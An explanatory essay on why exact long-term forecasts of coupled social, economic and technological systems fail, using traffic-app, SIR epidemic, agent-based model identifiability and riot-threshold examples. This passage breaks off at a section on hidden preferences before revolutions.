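# Forecasting techno-socio-economic systems: multiple paths, hidden variables and history dependence as limits on prediction

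## What a techno-socio-economic system is, and what a forecast of one claims

A techno-socio-economic system is one in which people, institutions and technology interact so strongly that nobody can model any of them alone. Common examples are cities, financial markets, epidemics and online platforms. Planners, companies and governments want forecasts of such systems, and short-term forecasts are often useful. Exact long-term forecasts fail because different paths can lead to the same outcome, decisive variables go unmeasured, and the same rules can produce different outcomes depending on chance and history. These explanations come from sociology, economics, epidemiology and complexity science (the study of systems whose collective behaviour differs from that of their parts).

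Much of this framing comes from Dirk Helbing of ETH Zurich and from FuturICT, the European research programme of 2010 to 2013 whose scientific work he coordinated. Helbing and his colleagues proposed using models of society to answer a different sort of question, about what follows if certain conditions hold.

### Traffic steered by navigation apps

Road traffic is a techno-socio-economic system whose parts are easy to name. People drive, a road authority sets the speed limits and signals, and a company runs the navigation app. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023) divides drivers into two groups. App users take whichever route the app currently reports as fastest, and everyone else chooses by fixed preferences. The app users' choices change the flow of traffic, which changes travel times and, in turn, the app's recommendations.

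Each of these descriptions of a driver is a local rule, which describes how one person, firm or device responds to the conditions around it. The state of the system is the value, at one moment, of every variable that affects what happens next. Here it includes the number of cars on each stretch of road and the times shown in the app. A macroscopic outcome is a property of the whole system, such as the average journey time, that no driver chooses.

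An agent-based model connects the two levels. It is a computer simulation in which many individual actors follow local rules and the modeller observes the macroscopic outcome. Helbing and Balietti (2010), in *From Social Simulation to Integrative System Design*, a white paper for the European Union, recommend the method partly because the modeller need not assume anything in advance about how the whole system behaves.

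As a toy example, suppose 1,000 drivers set out each half-hour for the same city centre. The motorway takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 50 cars on it, and the side road takes 15 minutes plus one minute for every 50 cars. App users take the road that was faster in the previous half-hour. If 625 drivers took the motorway and 375 the side road, both roads would take 22.5 minutes and nobody would have a reason to switch.

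If all 1,000 drivers use the app and start on the motorway, they need 30 minutes, while the empty side road would have taken 15. In the next round they all take the side road and need 35 minutes, and in the round after that they all return to the motorway. If only 100 drivers use the app, while 600 others always take the motorway and 300 always take the side road, the 100 still switch roads every round, but hardly anyone notices.

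| Drivers who follow the app | Motorway time | Side-road time | Average journey over two rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 1,000 | 10 or 30 min | 15 or 35 min | 32.5 min |
| 100 of 1,000 | 22 or 24 min | 21 or 23 min | 22.75 min |

The two runs have the same roads and the same rule for each app user, and differ only in the share of app users.

The toy drivers are cruder than real ones, who do not all jump at a one-minute difference. Modellers often use a logit rule instead, in which the share of drivers choosing route $i$ is

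$$p_i = \frac{e^{-\beta c_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\beta c_j}},$$

where $c_i$ is the travel time that drivers expect on route $i$ and $\beta$ measures how sharply they respond to differences. With $\beta = 0.5$ per minute, a route that is four minutes faster than its only rival attracts 88 per cent of the drivers. Garjani, Cherukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Stability of Information-Based Routing in Dynamic Transportation Networks*, used a rule of this family on a set of parallel routes between one origin and one destination, and let traffic density and route choice change at the same speed. They proved that a certain class of traffic information, which depends on how full the roads are, guarantees a single stable equilibrium without congestion. So the flip-flopping in the toy is not inevitable. It depends on what the app shows people.

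Other modelling choices also change the answer. *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management* (2017) reports a simulation of one example network in which growing app use diverts cars from freeways onto arterial roads, which have traffic lights and stop signs, until travel times on the possible routes even out at around 17 per cent usage. The calculation looks for a balance in which no driver gains by switching routes, so it could not have produced the oscillation in the table. According to *Route Recommendations for Traffic Management Under Learned Partial Driver Compliance* (2025), whether drivers follow advice depends on how credible it seems, how long the detour is, the traffic around them and their own preferences.

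### Three kinds of claim about Tuesday morning

A forecaster could tell the commuters on those two roads any of the following:

- "At 8:00 next Tuesday the motorway will take 24 minutes." This is a point forecast: one value of one quantity at one time.
- "At 8:00 next Tuesday there is a 70 per cent chance that the motorway will take less than 25 minutes." This is a probabilistic forecast, which gives the likelihood of the possible outcomes.
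- "If one driver in ten follows the app and the others keep to their habits, the motorway will take between 22 and 24 minutes." This is a what-if statement. It gives the outcomes that follow from stated conditions, without asserting that the conditions will hold.

Different evidence would count against each forecast. A journey of 31 minutes refutes the point forecast. No single Tuesday can refute the probabilistic one, so a critic would have to collect many occasions on which the forecaster gave a 70 per cent chance and check whether the event happened on about seven in ten of them. The what-if statement fails only if its conditions hold and the journey time falls outside the range. If half the drivers use the app, the statement is untested, which makes what-if claims easier to defend than they perhaps should be.

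One line of probability theory relates the last two kinds of claim. Let $Y$ be an outcome, such as a motorway time under 25 minutes, and let $c$ run over all the conditions that might obtain (one driver in ten uses the app, two in ten, and so on). Then

$$P(Y) = \sum_c P(Y \mid c)\,P(c).$$

A probabilistic forecast gives the left-hand side, the overall probability of $Y$. A what-if analysis gives $P(Y \mid c)$, or just a range for $Y$, for the conditions asked about, and does not estimate $P(c)$. Anyone who can supply $P(c)$ for every condition can turn what-if results into a forecast. That may be feasible for next Tuesday's traffic, but for traffic in fifteen years, $P(c)$ would have to cover elections, fuel prices and apps not yet invented.

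Helbing and Balietti had this distinction in mind when they wrote that people should understand the predictions of social models as "model implications" and not as forecasts. By this they meant statements of which outcome to expect, such as cooperation, free-riding or conflict, under certain boundary conditions, such as a set of regulations. But they gave Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, as an example of a forecast that worked, and they thought the effects of a central bank's interest rates were foreseeable up to a point.

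Terms for prediction vary in this literature. Helbing (2011), in *FuturICT*, uses "forecasting" to mean saying when something will happen, while a predictive model specifies the conditions under which it is likely to happen. San Miguel, Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Challenges in Complex Systems Science*, likewise prefer to keep "forecasting" for quantitative claims and use "prediction" for weaker ones, such as which type of behaviour a system will show. *Modelling complex systems of heterogeneous agents to better design sustainability transitions policy* (2015) notes that climate researchers use "projection" for a result that is conditional on a model's inputs. A claim that society is "predictable" can therefore be quite modest, depending on how the person making it uses the word.

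### FuturICT and its view of prediction

FuturICT was a bid for one of the largest research grants the European Union had ever offered. In 2009 the European Commission launched its Flagship programme for future and emerging technologies, with up to €1 billion over ten years for each winner. Twenty-one projects expressed interest. In May 2011 FuturICT and five other finalists each received €1.5 million to work out their proposals. The mathematician Steven Bishop of University College London was FuturICT's coordinator, and Helbing was its scientific coordinator. The consortium announced through idw, a German science news service, that its proposal had come first among the 21 in the initial round.

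The summary of FuturICT's final proposal (FuturICT, 2012) described three main components. A "Planetary Nervous System" would gather data from phones, sensors and the web, a "Living Earth Simulator" would combine the data with models, and a "Global Participatory Platform" would open both to the public. Helbing explicitly ruled out including a copy of every person on Earth in the simulator, arguing that a useful model leaves out whatever is irrelevant to the question.

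*Towards a Living Earth Simulator* (Paolucci, Kossman and colleagues, 2013) organises the simulator around three questions. "What-is" requires an accurate picture of the present, such as how many cars are on each road and how many drivers are following the app. "What-if" concerns the effects of interventions, such as the app sending some drivers one way and some the other. "What-next" concerns which developments are likely, so that the system can issue warnings. The team planned to compare its what-next predictions with its what-if analyses once new data had come in.

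FuturICT did not aim to predict the distant future: "Long-term forecasts are simply not a goal of FuturICT." Helbing's 2011 paper contains nearly the same sentence but allows exceptions for a few global trends, such as population growth. Paolucci and colleagues explain the position with a traffic example. On a road close to capacity, one truck overtaking another can cause traffic to break down. Nobody knows which truck it will be or when, but a breakdown will happen sooner or later. Waiting for a forecast of the exact moment is useless, but a policy can keep the road out of the critical state without one.

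The programme did promise short-term probabilities. In *From Social Data Mining to Forecasting Socio-Economic Crisis* (2010), Helbing and Balietti had cited weather forecasting as proof that a complex system can be predicted within limits, while warning that a published prediction about society becomes part of what it predicts. Helbing later told a journalist, in Swissinfo's *Big data sociology, a trend for the future?*, that the simulator would produce "something like a weather forecast", with probabilities for a couple of days ahead. The philosopher David Weinberger had made a larger claim in *Scientific American*, describing FuturICT as a machine that would predict the future. The researchers' own writing sometimes encouraged this view. Paolucci and colleagues, for example, listed the likelihood of a financial crisis among the simulator's planned estimates.

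FuturICT's bid failed on 28 January 2013, when the Commission chose two other finalists, a graphene project and the Human Brain Project (CORDIS, *Flagships of Science*). About a year later Helbing told Swissinfo that no funding instrument existed for the full vision. A much smaller successor, FuturICT 2.0, ran from February 2017 to December 2020 under Paolucci's coordination. It had about €2.6 million, roughly a quarter of one per cent of the sum at stake in 2013, according to the project flyer from FLAG-ERA, a network of research funders (*FuturICT 2.0*, 2016). FuturICT therefore left a position on prediction but no results from a simulator at the planned scale, so evidence on how well what-if analysis works has to come from elsewhere, especially epidemiology.

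### The argument in outline

To forecast a system, one needs to know how it moves and where it is now. In symbols,

$$x_{t+1} = F(x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t), \qquad Y_t = g(x_t).$$

Here $x_t$ is the state at time $t$, and $F$ is the combined effect of all the local rules. The parameters $\theta$ are fixed quantities, such as the share of drivers with the app in the toy model. The term $\varepsilon_t$ represents chance events, such as a car breaking down or a truck pulling out. The function $g$ computes the macroscopic outcome $Y_t$ from the state. The argument against exact long-term forecasts has three premises, and each concerns a different part of this expression.

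1. The same outcome can come about in different ways, a situation that modellers call equifinality. Many combinations of $F$ and $\theta$ can generate the same record of $Y$, so a good fit to the past does not reveal the mechanism. A month of crowded side streets is what one would expect if an app were diverting drivers, and also what one would expect from roadworks on the motorway.
2. Decisive variables are unmeasured. Sensors count the cars on a road, but they do not register how many of the drivers trust their app. Part of $x_t$ or $\theta$ is missing, and the missing part may settle the outcome.
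3. The same rules can lead to different ends, depending on chance and history. Even a forecaster who knew $F$ and $\theta$ perfectly could not know the future values of $\varepsilon_t$, and in some systems a small early event decides which of several lasting end states the system reaches.

Modellers therefore cannot make exact long-term forecasts, but they can forecast a range of outcomes under a stated condition. To do this, they can run every model that fits the record, try all the plausible values of the missing quantities, repeat each run with different chance events, and report the range of results. The meaning of "long-term" depends on the system, and may be hours for traffic on a motorway and decades for the size of a population.

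All three premises appear in the writings of Helbing's circle, though scattered. FuturICT's proposal summary notes that in some networks the same causes may have different effects, that the same effects may have different causes, and that details of history may matter. Helbing and Balietti add that the relevant variables of a society are often unknown or hard to measure, and that researchers usually have only one human history to study, with no equivalent societies to compare. San Miguel and colleagues explain that where a system is sensitive to its starting conditions, point predictions go wrong beyond short horizons even if the model is perfect, because nobody can measure those conditions without error. These texts include the limits in lists of difficulties. The size of each limit varies a great deal between systems and has to be established empirically.

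## Different paths to the same outcome

The term equifinality, which means that one outcome can be reached in different ways, comes from the German biologist Hans Driesch. He separated the first cells of a sea-urchin embryo and found that each could still grow into a complete larva. Ludwig von Bertalanffy, the founder of general systems theory, extended the idea to open systems, such as organisms and societies, which exchange matter or energy with their surroundings.

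Researchers now use "equifinality" in two senses, and the difference matters for forecasting. Process equifinality means that different histories lead to the same end state. Farming, for example, began independently in several regions, for different reasons and by different routes. Model equifinality means that different models, or one model with different parameter values, fit the same data equally well. This is a familiar problem in hydrology, where many combinations of parameter values can reproduce the same record of a river's flow. A planner who cannot tell from crowded side streets whether an app or roadworks caused them has the same problem.

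The claim that equifinality limits prediction rests mainly on model equifinality. An epidemic model simple enough to solve on paper shows how severe this limit can be.

### Two epidemics with the same early curve

Epidemiologists often start from the SIR model, which divides a population into susceptible, infectious and recovered people. If $S$ and $I$ are the susceptible and infectious shares of the population, then

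$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta S I, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta S I - \gamma I.$$

The transmission rate $\beta$ (unrelated to the $\beta$ of the route-choice formula) is the number of people one infectious person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible. The recovery rate is $\gamma$, so people stay infectious for $1/\gamma$ days on average. At the start of an outbreak, nearly everyone is susceptible ($S$ is close to 1), so infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - \gamma$. Early case counts therefore determine only the difference $\beta - \gamma$, not $\beta$ and $\gamma$ separately.

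Here is a pair of epidemics with the same difference:

| | Epidemic A | Epidemic B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transmission rate | 0.4 per day | 0.3 per day |
| Recovery rate | 0.2 per day | 0.1 per day |
| Early growth rate | 0.2 per day | 0.2 per day |
| Average infectious period | 5 days | 10 days |
| Reproduction number | 2 | 3 |
| Share infectious at the peak | 15% | 30% |
| Share infected by the end | 80% | 94% |
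| Early growth rate after a 60% cut in transmission | −0.04 per day | +0.02 per day |

Infections double every three and a half days in both cases, so an official who counts infectious people each day sees almost the same curve. Even on the day when 1 per cent of the population is infectious, the two counts differ by less than 2 per cent, far less than the error in most real counts.

What happens later depends on the ratio $R_0 = \beta/\gamma$, the reproduction number. It is the average number of people whom one infectious person infects when everyone else is susceptible. The share $z$ of people infected by the end satisfies

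$$1 - z = e^{-R_0 z}.$$

The left side is the share of people who escape infection. Over the whole epidemic, each person has on average $R_0 z$ contacts that would pass on the disease. If these contacts fall at random, the chance of having none is $e^{-R_0 z}$. Solving the equation numerically gives 80 per cent infected in epidemic A and 94 per cent in epidemic B, a difference of about 140,000 infections in a city of a million people.

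If restrictions cut transmission by 60 per cent from the outset, the transmission rate in epidemic A falls from 0.4 to 0.16, below the recovery rate of 0.2, and the outbreak dies out. In epidemic B it falls from 0.3 to 0.12, above the recovery rate of 0.1. Infections double every five weeks, and if the restrictions stay in place the epidemic eventually reaches about 31 per cent of the population. A cut ends an epidemic only if it exceeds $1 - 1/R_0$, which is 50 per cent for A and 67 per cent for B. An official who has seen only the early curve cannot know whether a 60 per cent cut is enough.

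Clum and Mixon (2020), in *Parameter estimation in the SIR model from early infections*, state the general rule that the difference between the rates governs the short term and their ratio governs the long term. The effect on forecasts can be much larger than in the table. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, generated an artificial epidemic from the SIR model and then fitted the same model to its early weeks, so they had the correct model and only needed to recover its parameters. Two fitted settings matched the early data identically but predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart. The forecast depended on the infectious period they used to start the fitting, which was an arbitrary choice.

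Differences in how long people stay infectious can produce such large gaps. If people were infectious for only one day, a transmission rate of 1.2 per day would again give growth of 0.2 per day. But the reproduction number would be 1.2, and only about 1.5 per cent of the population would be infectious at the peak, compared with 30 per cent in epidemic B.

### Identifiability

A parameter is identifiable if the available data can single out its value, and a model is identifiable if the data can distinguish it from rival models. Statisticians call a parameter or model structurally identifiable if perfect and unlimited data would be enough to do this, and practically identifiable if finite and noisy data are enough. The rates of epidemics A and B are structurally identifiable, since a perfect record of either outbreak would reveal them, but they are not practically identifiable in the early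 weeks, when officials have to decide about restrictions.

Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne (2023) examine how long this lasts in *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time*. They simulated outbreaks with known parameters, added a little noise to the daily counts, and calculated how much more probable the true value of each quantity became as the data came in. They also treated the initial share of susceptible people as unknown, since some people might already have been immune from earlier infections. In their main example, the true growth rate became more than 25 times as probable after five days of observation. The size and timing of the peak also became clear fairly early. But the reproduction number and the final size of the outbreak became clear almost as slowly as the individual rates, and some of the information arrived only after the peak, when the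 speed of the decline revealed the recovery rate.

Case and colleagues also found that milder outbreaks are generally harder to learn from. So the more successfully a government holds down an epidemic, the harder it is to estimate what its measures achieved. Their results assume a researcher who starts with very little knowledge, so the problem is worst with a new pathogen. For many diseases, doctors already know roughly how long patients stay infectious, which helps considerably.

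Agent-based models of social life usually have more unknowns than the two or three in an SIR model, and they describe behaviour that is less regular than infection. Borile, Lenti and colleagues tested one of the simplest, a model of how people change their opinions, in *Bias and Identifiability in the Bounded Confidence Model* (2025). Each person holds an opinion between −1 and 1, and at each step two people meet at random. If their opinions differ by no more than a limit, called the confidence bound, both move towards each other by a fixed fraction of the gap, called the convergence rate. Otherwise neither opinion changes. For example, with a bound of 0.5 and a rate of 0.25, people at 0.1 and 0.5 would move to 0.2 and 0.4, but with a bound of 0.3 neither would move. Depending on the bound, the population reaches consensus or splits into separate camps.

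The researchers gave themselves data that nobody studying a real population could expect. They ran the model with parameters they had chosen, and then tried to recover these parameters while knowing everyone's starting opinion, every meeting, and whether each meeting had changed anyone's mind. (They used a slightly randomised version of the rule, in which people just inside the bound sometimes ignore each other, so that they could calculate the probability of any given record.)

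They recovered the confidence bound almost exactly when they already knew the convergence rate. When they knew the confidence bound instead, they consistently overestimated the convergence rate by 10 to 15 per cent. Their explanation is that only successful meetings carry information about the rate, and that meetings succeed more often when opinions are already converging quickly. When both parameters were unknown, there was one clear best estimate for some true values. For others, the best estimate lay in what they call a "flat valley", a band of different combinations that fit the record almost equally well.

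The failure was practical rather than structural, because the valley still contained a single best answer that researchers could eventually have found with more data. The results also come from artificial data. Still, the model had only two parameters and the observations were almost ideal. Borile and colleagues expect the problem to get worse in richer models, and when researchers see only summary figures such as the number of people in each camp.

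*No Free Lunch when Estimating Simulation Parameters* (2021) tested nine methods of estimating parameters on 41 simulation models, 21 of them agent-based. The test ran each model with known parameters, treated the output as if it were real data, and checked whether any method could recover the parameters. A score of 1 meant perfect recovery and 0 meant no improvement on guessing the average value. Of the 21 agent-based models, 10 had at least one parameter on which every method scored below 0.1, and 14 had at least one on which every method scored below 0.3.

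Parameters were unidentifiable for different reasons. In a simulation of the ancient Anasazi people of North America, the basic fertility rate and the age at which women stopped having children had much the same effect on total population, so population figures could not separate them. In a simulation of Ebola policy, the ability to trace contacts was unidentifiable because it had far less effect than the effectiveness of a serum and the delay in giving it. According to the paper, this second kind of failure is useful for policy because it shows which factors matter less. The paper also warns that failures will be more common in practice, because the test assumed data that researchers often cannot get, such as each employee's personal threshold for adopting an innovation.

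### Fitting several patterns at once

When many models fit one series of data, checking them against other data can rule some out. Grimm, Revilla and colleagues (2005), in *Pattern-oriented modeling of agent-based complex systems*, drew on work in ecology to turn this into a general strategy for simulation. Topping, Dalkvist and Grimm (2012) applied it to a detailed simulation of field voles in *Post-Hoc Pattern-Oriented Testing and Tuning of an Existing Large Model*. They describe it as using several observed patterns, at different scales, to choose a model's structure, test rival versions of its main processes and set its parameters. Reproducing only the total number of voles is weak evidence for a model's rules. Also reproducing where they live and how their numbers rise and fall is stronger evidence, because the model has had more chances to fail. *The world is not enough* (2005), a press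 release from Grimm's research centre, UFZ, suggested that the method would also work for financial markets, traffic and town planning.

*Alleviating Non-identifiability* (Wang, Ren and Yang, 2024) gives a quantitative example from financial markets. Two parameter settings fit the data from a flash crash, a very sudden collapse in prices, equally well but imply different causes. Under one setting, traders bought or sold a large volume at whatever price was available. Under the other, they placed and then cancelled a large volume of orders, which can be a sign of market manipulation. Before writing new rules, a regulator would want to know which of these happened.

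To measure the problem, Wang and colleagues define a "non-identifiable set": all the parameter settings whose simulated data come within a chosen tolerance of the real data. The share of all possible settings that belong to this set measures how badly the data fail to discriminate. With $K$ series of data, the share that remains is

$$P = r_1 \times r_2 \times \dots \times r_K,$$

where $r_1$ is the share of settings that fit the first series, and each later $r_k$ is the share of the remaining settings that also fit series $k$. If each series eliminated nine in ten of the remaining settings, four series would leave one setting in 10,000.

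Wang and colleagues simulated a stock exchange with 250 traders. Half of them posted offers to buy or sell at a stated price, and the other half traded against these offers. The researchers generated an hour of trading from known parameters, then tried 10,000 combinations of two of the model's six parameters, holding the other four at their true values. Many combinations fitted when they compared only the prices. After they added the volume of trade, then the price changes, then the gap between the best buying and selling prices, only the true combination still fitted.

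Additional data help only if they carry new information. Wang and colleagues confirmed this by feeding in the price series multiplied by 2 and by −2, which eliminated nothing. The same is true of epidemics. If a fixed fraction of infected people die after a fixed delay, deaths in epidemics A and B both grow at 0.2 per day, so adding the death count to the case count does not help an official tell them apart. A study of how long patients stay infectious would distinguish them, because the infectious period is five days in one and ten in the other. D'Amour and colleagues report that epidemiologists who advise governments use such outside evidence, drawing on clinical data for the infectious period and on surveys of people's contacts for transmission.

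Wang and colleagues then calibrated their model to one hour of real trading in a single stock on the Shenzhen exchange in 2019. Fitting three series instead of one reduced the error in the simulated price by 37.9 per cent. This is encouraging, but the closer fit does not show that the calibration found the true parameters, which the researchers knew only in the artificial market. Nor does it show that two kinds of simulated trader adequately describe the people and programs trading that morning.

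Matching several patterns can fix the parameters of a given model and still leave open whether it is the right model, as in *Multi-objective Bayesian inference in an agent-based model of zebrafish patterns* (Liu and Volkening, 2026). Liu and Volkening used a simulation of how pigment cells form the stripes on a zebrafish, with more than sixty parameters and thousands of interacting cells. The target data again came from the model itself, so the right answer was known. Matching one type of fish at one moment was not enough to recover the parameters they were looking for, but combining a few comparisons was, for instance by including mutant fish that lack one type of cell and have spots instead of stripes. They then let the rules vary as well as the parameters, searched more than 80 candidate rules, and found a simpler model that was also consistent with the data.

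Biologists can study mutant fish to see what happens when one part of the system is missing, whereas most social data come from a single history in which nothing was removed. The choice of pattern also matters, because parameter combinations with similar averages can have very different underlying structures. *Complementary Characterization of Agent-Based Models via Computational Mechanics and Diffusion Models* (2025) therefore recommends comparing the whole shape of a model's output. In the toy traffic model, for example, a forecaster who looked only at the average number of cars on the motorway would miss the traffic switching back and forth between the two roads.

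### Generating a phenomenon without explaining it

Many agent-based modellers look for simple local rules that produce a phenomenon when simulated. Conte and Paolucci (2014), both supporters of agent-based modelling, argue in *On agent-based modeling and computational social science* that finding such rules proves rather little. The rules give a sufficient explanation, meaning one way the phenomenon could arise, but not a necessary one, because other rules might have produced it too.

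Modellers have produced cooperation from agents who return favours and injuries in kind, punish cheats even when doing so leaves them worse off, or care about reputation, and from competition between groups. They have produced social norms from punishment, from people's expectations about one another, and from habit. Conte and Paolucci think some of this variety exists in society as well as in the models. People conform for different reasons, some by imitating others and some because they accept a rule, and the resulting group behaviour can look the same. This is process equifinality, and no improvement in modelling would remove it.

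They blame the rest on how modellers work. A typical modeller starts from the known result, looks for the smallest set of rules that will produce it, and stops there. The rules are not based on any theory of how people think, and a modeller trying to produce a different result will choose different ones. Of the 38 simulation papers they counted in the 2013 volume of the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation*, 30 followed the advice to keep the model simple.

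Conte and Paolucci want agents with more realistic minds, which would tie the rules to psychological evidence. Such models are harder to calibrate, as they partly acknowledge. A richer agent has more parameters, and the evidence on identifiability suggests that many of them could not be estimated from social data alone. So their proposal makes sense only if psychologists can measure the additional parameters separately, as doctors measure an infectious period. Otherwise, a simple model with two unknowns, tested against several patterns, may be the better choice.

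*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) makes the same complaint about simulations whose agents are large language models. These simulations add another source of uncertainty, because the effect of a rule depends on how the language model interprets it. The paper responds by comparing several candidate mechanisms and estimating the uncertainty that comes from interpretation.

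Conte and Paolucci give two possible explanations for why political leaders suddenly lose their supporters. In the first, people notice that others disagree with them, become less confident and change their minds. In the second, people committed to a leader ignore unwelcome evidence until the gap between their views and everyone else's is too wide to maintain. Both explanations involve a threshold and lead to an abrupt collapse. A statistical model might predict the date of the collapse without showing which explanation is correct. But a campaign that made supporters more confident would steady their opinions in the first case and might not in the second.

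### When equifinality helps

Process equifinality makes some forecasts easier. Epidemic C, with a transmission rate of 0.2 and a recovery rate of 0.1 per day, has a reproduction number of 2, the same as epidemic A, and goes through the same stages at half the speed. Anyone who knows the reproduction number can forecast that either epidemic will infect about 80 per cent of a population that takes no precautions, without knowing which one is under way. The final share also barely changes if epidemic A begins with 100 infectious travellers in a large city instead of 10, although the peak comes about 12 days sooner.

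So a forecaster may know the end state of a system but not when the system will reach it. Similarly, in the traffic model of Garjani and colleagues, suitable information leaves the roads with only one stable equilibrium. This qualifies the first premise of the argument against long-term forecasting, because multiple possible histories do not prevent a forecaster from predicting the outcome if they all converge. But the forecaster has to know that they converge, and a good fit to past data is not enough to show this. Two models can both fit the state in which a system has settled but differ on whether it could have settled in another.

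Model equifinality does little harm to short-term forecasts while conditions stay the same. Epidemics A and B, for example, give the same forecast for next week. Case and colleagues found that the SIR model is better at forecasting the timing and height of a peak than at revealing the mechanism behind it. Conte and Paolucci accept that predictions can be accurate without explanation, especially with large amounts of data.

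Forecasters cannot escape the problem by relying on statistics instead of mechanisms. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 statistical models to predict pressure inside the eye from genetic data, differing only in which of several nearly interchangeable genetic markers they used. All of them performed about equally well on the mainly British population that had supplied the data. Their performance varied much more widely on people from other backgrounds, and a model's score in the first group was a poor guide to its score in the second.

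A new policy also changes the conditions, so model equifinality is most harmful to forecasts of interventions. How harmful it is depends on the policy. If officials plan a 60 per cent cut in transmission, they need to know whether they face epidemic A or epidemic B. A 70 per cent cut would end both, so if that cut is feasible, they do not need to find out. What-if analysis uses this by keeping every model that fits the data and comparing policies across all of them.

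## Hidden variables

An official who cannot tell epidemic A from epidemic B lacks one number, the infectious period, and a study of patients could supply it. Many missing quantities are harder to obtain. A hidden variable is a quantity that affects the outcome and that the forecaster does not observe. There are three kinds, which differ in how much more effort would help:

- Some variables are measurable, but the forecaster has no measurements. A navigation company knows how many drivers follow its app, while the road authority usually has to guess.
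- Some are measurable only with error. Blood tests can show roughly how many people are already immune to a disease, but officials test only a sample, and some tests give wrong results.
- Some are not knowable in advance. A commuter who will decide on Tuesday morning whether to drive has no intention yet that a survey could record, and a general planning a coup has one but will not admit it.

Forecasters may also not know that a variable matters, a gap that Helbing and Balietti call "unknown unknowns". Whether a missing variable affects a forecast depends on how sensitive the outcome is to it, and in some models the outcome is extremely sensitive.

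### Two crowds that look alike

In a crowd on the verge of a riot, one person may be ready to break a window alone, while another would join only if half the crowd already had. The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined a person's threshold as the number of others who must act before that person does. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to exceed the costs, such as the risk of arrest, which falls as the riot grows.

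Suppose 100 people are in a square, and each will join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined.

If a second person with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first window still breaks, but the riot ends there because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters and there is only one.

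To work out the result for any crowd, let $r_t$ be the share of the crowd rioting at step $t$, and let $G(x)$ be the share of people whose threshold is $x$ or lower. Everyone whose threshold the riot has reached joins at the next step, so

$$r_{t+1} = G(r_t),$$

and the riot stops growing when $G(r) = r$. In the first crowd $G(0)$ is 1 per cent, $G(1\%)$ is 2 per cent and $G(2\%)$ is 3 per cent, so the riot keeps growing. In the second, $G(0)$ and $G(1\%)$ are both 1 per cent.

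Granovetter imagined that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching one troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same in both.

### What averages and surveys miss

The average threshold is 49.50 in the first crowd and 49.51 in the second, so a forecaster who works from averages will predict the same outcome for both. A survey of 50 of the 100 people has an even chance of missing the one person who differs. People may also not know their own thresholds precisely. Granovetter suggests that someone with a threshold of 17 per cent might be unable to tell a crowd in which 15 per cent are rioting from one in which 20 per cent are.

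Evenly spaced thresholds are artificial, so Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. The outcome then depends on their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread. As the standard deviation rises to about 12.2, the final number of rioters grows slowly to about six. Just beyond that value, the number jumps to nearly 100.

Suppose the true standard deviation of the thresholds is 12, which gives about four rioters, and a pollster questions 400 people who all know their thresholds and answer honestly. The standard error of the estimate is roughly $12/\sqrt{2 \times 400}$, or 0.42, so the plausible values are about 11.2 to 12.8. The pollster therefore can't tell whether a handful of people or the whole crowd will riot. Ruling out a standard deviation of 12.2 would take a survey of about 7,000 people.

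Even with a perfect survey of a city, a forecaster would not know who will turn up in a given crowd. Granovetter supposed that a city's thresholds are spread evenly, as in the first crowd, and that crowds of 100 gather at random. About 37 per cent of crowds would contain nobody with a threshold of 0, and another 14 per cent would contain one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1. About half of the crowds would therefore produce at most one rioter, while others would produce large riots, even though all came from the same population.

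Friendships also affect the outcome. When Granovetter simulated crowds in which friends had more influence than strangers, the first crowd's riot usually shrank to a single rioter, and the second crowd's rarely grew beyond five or ten. At least for the first crowd, a forecaster would need to know who is friends with whom as well as everyone's threshold.

Thresholds are hard to measure before people act, but they can be partly inferred from the order in which people acted on an earlier occasion. Granovetter describes a test of this idea by David Dozier, who used data on when women in 23 Korean villages adopted family planning. Dozier estimated thresholds from the women's characteristics in 18 villages, then predicted adoption in the other five. When the characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, his predictions were worse than those of ordinary regression, which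 ignored thresholds. When they explained more than half, his predictions were far better, and many were almost perfect. So partial knowledge of a hidden variable can lead to worse predictions than leaving it out. Granovetter also cautions that researchers could not have measured some of the characteristics before the women made their decisions.

Real crowds may be less fragile than Granovetter's. In his model people follow their thresholds exactly, and Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, relaxed that assumption. In their version, a person with threshold $T$ who sees $L$ per cent of the crowd rioting takes part with probability

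$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{0.2(T-L)}}.$$

People far from their thresholds nearly always do what the original model predicts, but people near their thresholds are unpredictable. With one rioter in a crowd of 100, someone with a threshold of 2 has a 45 per cent chance of joining, so the lack of anyone with a threshold of 1 no longer reliably stops the riot. People can also leave a riot after joining.

Macy and Evtushenko simulated crowds whose thresholds were drawn from Granovetter's bell curve at the critical standard deviation of 12.2. When people followed their thresholds exactly, almost everyone rioted in about a quarter of the crowds, and the riots fizzled out in the rest. When randomness was added to people's decisions, practically every crowd of 100 was rioting within 25 steps, and every crowd of 1,000 within 10, but crowds of 10 remained hard to predict. In crowds with too few instigators,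 randomness made the outcome less predictable, because it sometimes started riots that would otherwise never have begun.

These results come from simulations, and how erratically real rioters behave is an open question. But they suggest that a forecaster needs to know the exact thresholds mainly for small groups or short periods. For a large crowd over a long period, a survey of average willingness to join may be enough.

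### Hidden preferences and the revolutions of 1989

Some variables are hidden because people conceal them. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) uses this to explain why the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions surprised almost everyone. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive the unrest.

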